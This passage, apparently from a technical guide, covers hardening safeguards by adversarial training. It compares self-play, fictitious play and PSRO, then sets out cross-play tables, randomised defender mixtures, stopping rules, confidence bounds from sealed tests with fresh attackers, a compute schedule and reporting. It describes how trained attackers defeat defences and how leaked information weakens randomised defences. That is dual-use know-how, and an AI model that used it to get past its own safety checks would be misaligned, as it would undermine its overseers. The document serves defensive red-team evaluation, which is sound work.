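This is weaker evidence against keeping a history than it seems. The researchers chose the winner, number 7, by testing every controller from the latest-only scheme against the saved attackers. Number 6 could no longer handle random noise, and number 9 could no longer handle correct readings. Saving every controller and choosing later therefore supplied some of the protection that a history provides during training. The researchers also used the same attackers for the choice and the final comparison, which biases the comparison in the winner's favor. Quick and colleagues warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results.

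Angliss and colleagues trained their Pokémon agents with self-play, fictitious play and double oracle for equal numbers of steps. Some agents started from scratch and others from a model that had learned to imitate human games. The researchers repeated the comparison with sets of 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams of Pokémon. Averaged over the four sets, the Elo ratings were:

| Starting point | Self-play | Fictitious play | Double oracle |
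|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 1614 | 1617 | 1543 |
| Imitation of human games | 1690 | 1709 | 1680 |

They found no clear winner but judged fictitious play the most reliable. It had the highest rating in four of the eight comparisons, self-play in three and double oracle in one. It led self-play by 11 points on average, which means winning about 52% of games on the usual Elo scale. Starting from human games added about 102 points, equivalent to winning 64% of games, so the starting point mattered much more than the scheme. Their fictitious-play agent was the latest response to the pool, not the pool's average, so the ratings do not measure the strategy that Robinson's theorem covers.

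All three schemes produced agents that a new opponent could beat. The researchers trained a new attacker against the top-rated agent for each of four sets of teams. These four agents included at least one from each scheme. After 3 million training steps, the attackers won about 100% of games against all four.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that the elaborate schemes may be unnecessary. They compared seven algorithms on five games with hidden information, all small enough that exploitability could be calculated exactly. Three were policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a strategy towards choices that score better. These were magnetic mirror descent and two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and PPG. All three limit the size of each adjustment and encourage some randomness. The other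 four were neural fictitious self-play, PSRO, regularised Nash dynamics and ESCHER, which learns from how much better other choices would have done.

Over 7,000 training runs, none of those four outperformed the simpler methods. PSRO did poorly in three of the games, and in a fourth it found an exact equilibrium with only some random seeds.

Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge several limits to this result. Four of the five games are similar, and the researchers tested only the original version of PSRO, which has dozens of variants. Each run lasted 10 million steps, although early experiments suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving with more. The fixed number of steps probably disadvantages PSRO most, because it has to train a complete response in every round. The researchers also tried 50 settings for each algorithm in each game, which is more tuning than most hardening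 teams could do. Even so, small regularised steps are a serious option, and a team should have a reason for choosing a more complex scheme.

### Matching the scheme to the circumstances

The cost of one good response largely decides which schemes are possible:

affordable rounds = training budget / (cost of one attacker response + cost of one defender response)

If a team has 450 hours of computing and the two responses cost 30 and 20 hours, it can run nine rounds. If they cost 150 and 100 hours, it cannot finish two, and a scheme that relies on a growing pool will hardly get started. The other considerations are how cyclic the contest is and whether the team can store old opponents. The limits in this table are judgements and not experimental results:

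| Circumstances | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about five rounds | Train both sides at once, in small regularised steps |
| Five to twenty rounds, with room to store old attackers | Train against a pool of all past attackers, with extra weight on those that still succeed |
| Many cheap rounds, with equilibria that mix only a few strategies | Train against the equilibrium mixture |
| No room to store attackers | Take regularised steps and replay saved attacks |
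| Almost no cyclic part in the early cross-play tables | Train against the latest attacker, and replay old attacks as a check |

The equilibrium mixture is a poor choice if each new attack is only slightly more extreme than the last, because progress can be as slow as in Zhang and Sandholm's number game.

A more cyclic contest needs a larger pool of opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on tables of results from real games. They started with a pool of weak strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the pool on average. Training cycled when the pool was small, but above a critical pool size it reached the strongest strategy in almost every game. No pool was large enough in the disc game, which is purely cyclic, while a pool of one was enough in a fully transitive game.

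A team can't easily know the critical size in advance. *Spinning Tops* links it to the number of strategies in a layer, but *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021), which used records of real games, found that the smallest workable pool did not always match the size of the largest layer. A team should therefore keep every strategy it can and treat the return of an old attack as a sign that the pool is too small. If storage is limited, a smaller pool can still be useful. *Simulation-Free PSRO* keeps only a limited window of strategies, which lowered exploitability compared with earlier methods that also avoid filling in the table.

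Cross-play can be expensive too, if each attempt is a long task. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, calculated which pairings a team needs. Whether either side could gain by switching to another saved strategy depends only on how its strategies do against the other side's mixture. With n_D defences and n_A attacks in the table, of which s_D and s_A are in the mixtures, the number of necessary pairings is

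n_D × s_A + n_A × s_D − s_D × s_A

With twelve strategies on each side and three in each mixture, this is 63 of the 144 pairings. The team doesn't know the mixtures in advance, so Lanier and colleagues train a model to predict the missing results, then measure the pairings that seem most likely to change the equilibrium. Measuring 5% of the table per round took about a third as many simulations as measuring every pairing. In one test game it did not measurably reduce quality, with an exploitability of 0.024 compared with 0.036 for measuring every pairing. In a version of Colonel Blotto, where the equilibrium mixes 12 of the 21 strategies on each side, measuring every pairing was better, with an exploitability of 0.045 compared with 0.082.

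### What to deploy

The loop leaves the team with a collection of defenders. It can deploy the last one, a random mixture of several, or a single model trained to replace the mixture. In the running example, the worst cases are:

| Deployed defence | Attacker does not know the draw | Attacker knows the draw |
|---|---|---|
| The last specialist | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Even mixture of specialists | 0.5 | 0.9 |
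| D4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last defender is the easiest to deploy, but this choice has the weakest justification unless the cross-play table shows that it is also the best. Choosing the saved defender with the lowest worst-case figure takes no extra work, but the team should measure that defender again afterwards because its low figure is partly luck.

A mixture can be the best available defence. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that, in its model of image classification, some random mixture does better in the worst case than any single classifier. The example table differs because it contains D4, a generalist that beats every mixture of specialists, but a blue team cannot assume it will find such a defence.

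The mixture's advantage depends on secrecy. *Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (2018) distinguishes a hidden choice, where the attacker does not know what the defender drew, from a visible one. Real systems can fall in between, for example if the specialists take different amounts of time to respond. If the attacker learns the draw with probability λ and otherwise knows nothing about it, the success rate against the even mixture is

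0.5 × (1 − λ) + 0.9 × λ = 0.5 + 0.4λ

At λ = 0.25 the rate is already 0.6. In *Security Games with Information Leakage*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) studied guards whose positions an attacker can partly observe. They confirmed in experiments that the defender should plan for the leak, but also proved that a key part of calculating the best plan is computationally hard even in very simple security games.

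How often the system draws a specialist also matters. If it draws one and keeps it, an attacker who tries A1, A2 and A3 once each will succeed at least once 95.5% of the time, and can then repeat the attack that worked. If it draws again for every attempt, the attacker will still succeed at least once 87.5% of the time, but will learn nothing about the next draw from a success. Against D4, the chance of at least one success is 58%.

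*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) points out that a classifier used for critical decisions should always give the same answer to the same input. Its method therefore builds a deterministic classifier from a list of random draws fixed in advance. With enough draws, this classifier is likely to perform about as well under attack as the random one it replaces.

A team can also train a new model to imitate the mixture, but even a perfect imitation would only match its 0.5. Training the new model against the attackers' mixture is usually better. In the example, the best response to an even mixture of A1, A2 and A3 is D4. Either way, the new model is a new defence, so it needs its own column in the cross-play table and fresh attackers.

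### A stopping rule fixed in advance

A team that decides when to stop by looking at its latest results will tend to stop after a lucky one. A plateau in the results is also a poor signal to stop. In the wind-turbine study, only simultaneous training seemed to level off, and it did so with the attacker dominating the controller.

The rule should instead depend on fresh attackers with a stated budget. Here is one for a team that wants to show a success rate below 5%. After every third round, the team freezes its best saved defender and trains two new attackers against it, then applies the first condition that fits:

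1. If the stronger new attacker succeeds in at most 2% of attempts on new cases, training stops and the final test begins.
2. If its success rate has not fallen since the previous check, training stops and the team changes the scheme, the attacker or the design of the safeguard.
3. If the planned rounds are used up, training stops.
4. Otherwise, the new attackers join the pool and training continues.

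Only the first condition leads to the final test. After the second or third, the team has not met its target and keeps the final test sealed for a later version. The 2% threshold leaves a margin because, if a defence only just meets a 5% target, the final test would usually fail to show that it does.

### What a run of failures proves

If an attacker's true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence bound:

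p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

No success in 300 attempts therefore bounds the rate at about 1%. A few successes raise the bound:

| Successes in 300 attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 3.0% |
| 8 | 4.8% |

A 5% target thus allows up to eight successes, and a defence with a true rate of 2% would pass about 85% of the time. A 1% target allows none, and even a defence with a true rate of 0.1% would fail about one test in four, so a team with a 1% target needs more attempts. Even a 1% rate is risky if an attacker can keep trying, because at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed 63% of the time.

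The bound applies only to one attacker, with its particular training and budget, on tasks like those in the test. More attempts by the same attacker don't extend it to other attackers. Training more attackers helps a little. If a team trains five with the same method and different random seeds, and all five fail, then by the same formula with n = 5, up to 45% of such training runs could still produce a successful attacker. Getting that figure below 5% would take 59 runs, all producing attackers that fail, and the result still wouldn't apply to an attacker trained by another method.

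Repeated testing weakens the bound too. A defence with a true rate of 1% has a 5% chance of stopping all 300 attempts. If a team tests up to ten such versions and reports the first that stops them all, it has about a 40% chance of finding one. The bound also requires that the number of attempts not depend on the results as they come in. Lanier and colleagues note that ordinary bounds are too narrow when earlier results determine what to measure next, and they use wider ones that hold whenever sampling stops. For a 12-by-12 table with 200 attempts per pairing, their formula gives about ±17 percentage points for all pairings at once, compared with ±7 for an ordinary interval on a single pairing near 50%. For a final test, it is simpler to fix the number of attempts beforehand and use the test only once.

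Rudolph and colleagues similarly separated choosing settings from testing them. They tried all their settings with three random seeds each, then ran the best five again with ten new seeds, so that lucky runs in the first stage could not inflate the reported results.

### A complete schedule

The following plan divides 1,000 hours of computing on a fixed set of machines, assuming that they can run 200 attempts an hour:

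| Part | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Nine rounds, with 30 hours for the attacker and 20 for the defender in each | 450 |
| Cross-play | Nine defenders against nine loop attackers and six fresh ones, with 200 attempts per pairing, plus 15 hours of repeats | 150 |
| Fresh attackers during the loop | Two after each of rounds 3, 6 and 9, with 30 hours each | 180 |
| Sealed final test | Three outside attackers with 60 hours each, plus 40 hours of testing | 220 |

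Less than half of the budget goes to training. The rest goes to checking whether the training worked, and the fresh attackers from the first two checks also become training opponents. Each final attacker gets a third of the computing that went into the defender. The new attackers that beat the final Go defender used between 5% and 26% of that defender's computing.

**Before round 1**, the team writes down the target, the false-alarm limit, the stopping rule and what the attacker may know. It sets aside some attack families and 300 sealed tasks, and gives both to people outside the loop. It also trains the attacker until it regularly succeeds against the unprotected system, because the defender learns little from a weak attacker.

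In each round, the attacker trains against the pool of saved defenders, and the defender trains against the pool of saved attackers. The team saves both, fills in the new row and column of the cross-play table, and checks that the attacker has not become weaker or narrowed its range of attacks. If an old attack has started to work again, the team gives it more weight in the next round.

The team applies the stopping rule after rounds 3, 6 and 9. If training ends early with a pass, the team gives the unused hours to the final attackers.

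At the end, the team picks the saved defender or mixture with the lowest worst case, measures it again, and then freezes everything, including the false-alarm threshold. The outside group plants a weakness in a test copy to check that its search works, trains its three attackers on the real defence, and selects the strongest on ordinary test cases. Only that attacker runs on the 300 sealed tasks, once on each. The group also tests the held-out families and measures false alarms. Any repair after this point requires new sealed tasks and new attackers.

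A team with a quarter of this budget should cut rounds before it cuts the final test. It could run three rounds, skip the fresh attackers during the loop and train one outside attacker at the end.

### What to report

Where nobody can calculate exploitability exactly, one number is not enough. *NashPG* (2025), on finding equilibria in games, gives an approximate exploitability for its large games and adds the results of 1,024 direct matches against each rival method. For a safeguard, readers need at least the following:

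- the definition of a successful attack, who or what judged it, and how many judgements people checked
- the false-alarm limit, the measured false-alarm rate and any loss of usefulness
- the training scheme, the number of rounds, the opponents' weights and the number of complete runs, including abandoned ones
- the whole cross-play table, with the number of attempts per entry
- which defender the team deployed, how it chose that one, and whether the result depends on a hidden draw
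- each fresh attacker's starting model, type of method, computing budget, number of attempts and knowledge of the defence, with the results of those that failed
- whether the attackers found the planted weakness
- the stopping rule, the date the team fixed it, and the condition that ended training
- how many times anyone opened the sealed test, and what changed afterwards

The team can describe types of attack without publishing attacks that work. It should state the main result together with the test conditions, as in this made-up example: "The strongest of three outside attackers, each with 60 hours of training and full knowledge of the defence, succeeded on 4 of 300 sealed tasks. The 95% upper bound on that attacker's success rate is 3.0%, at a false-alarm rate of 1.8%."
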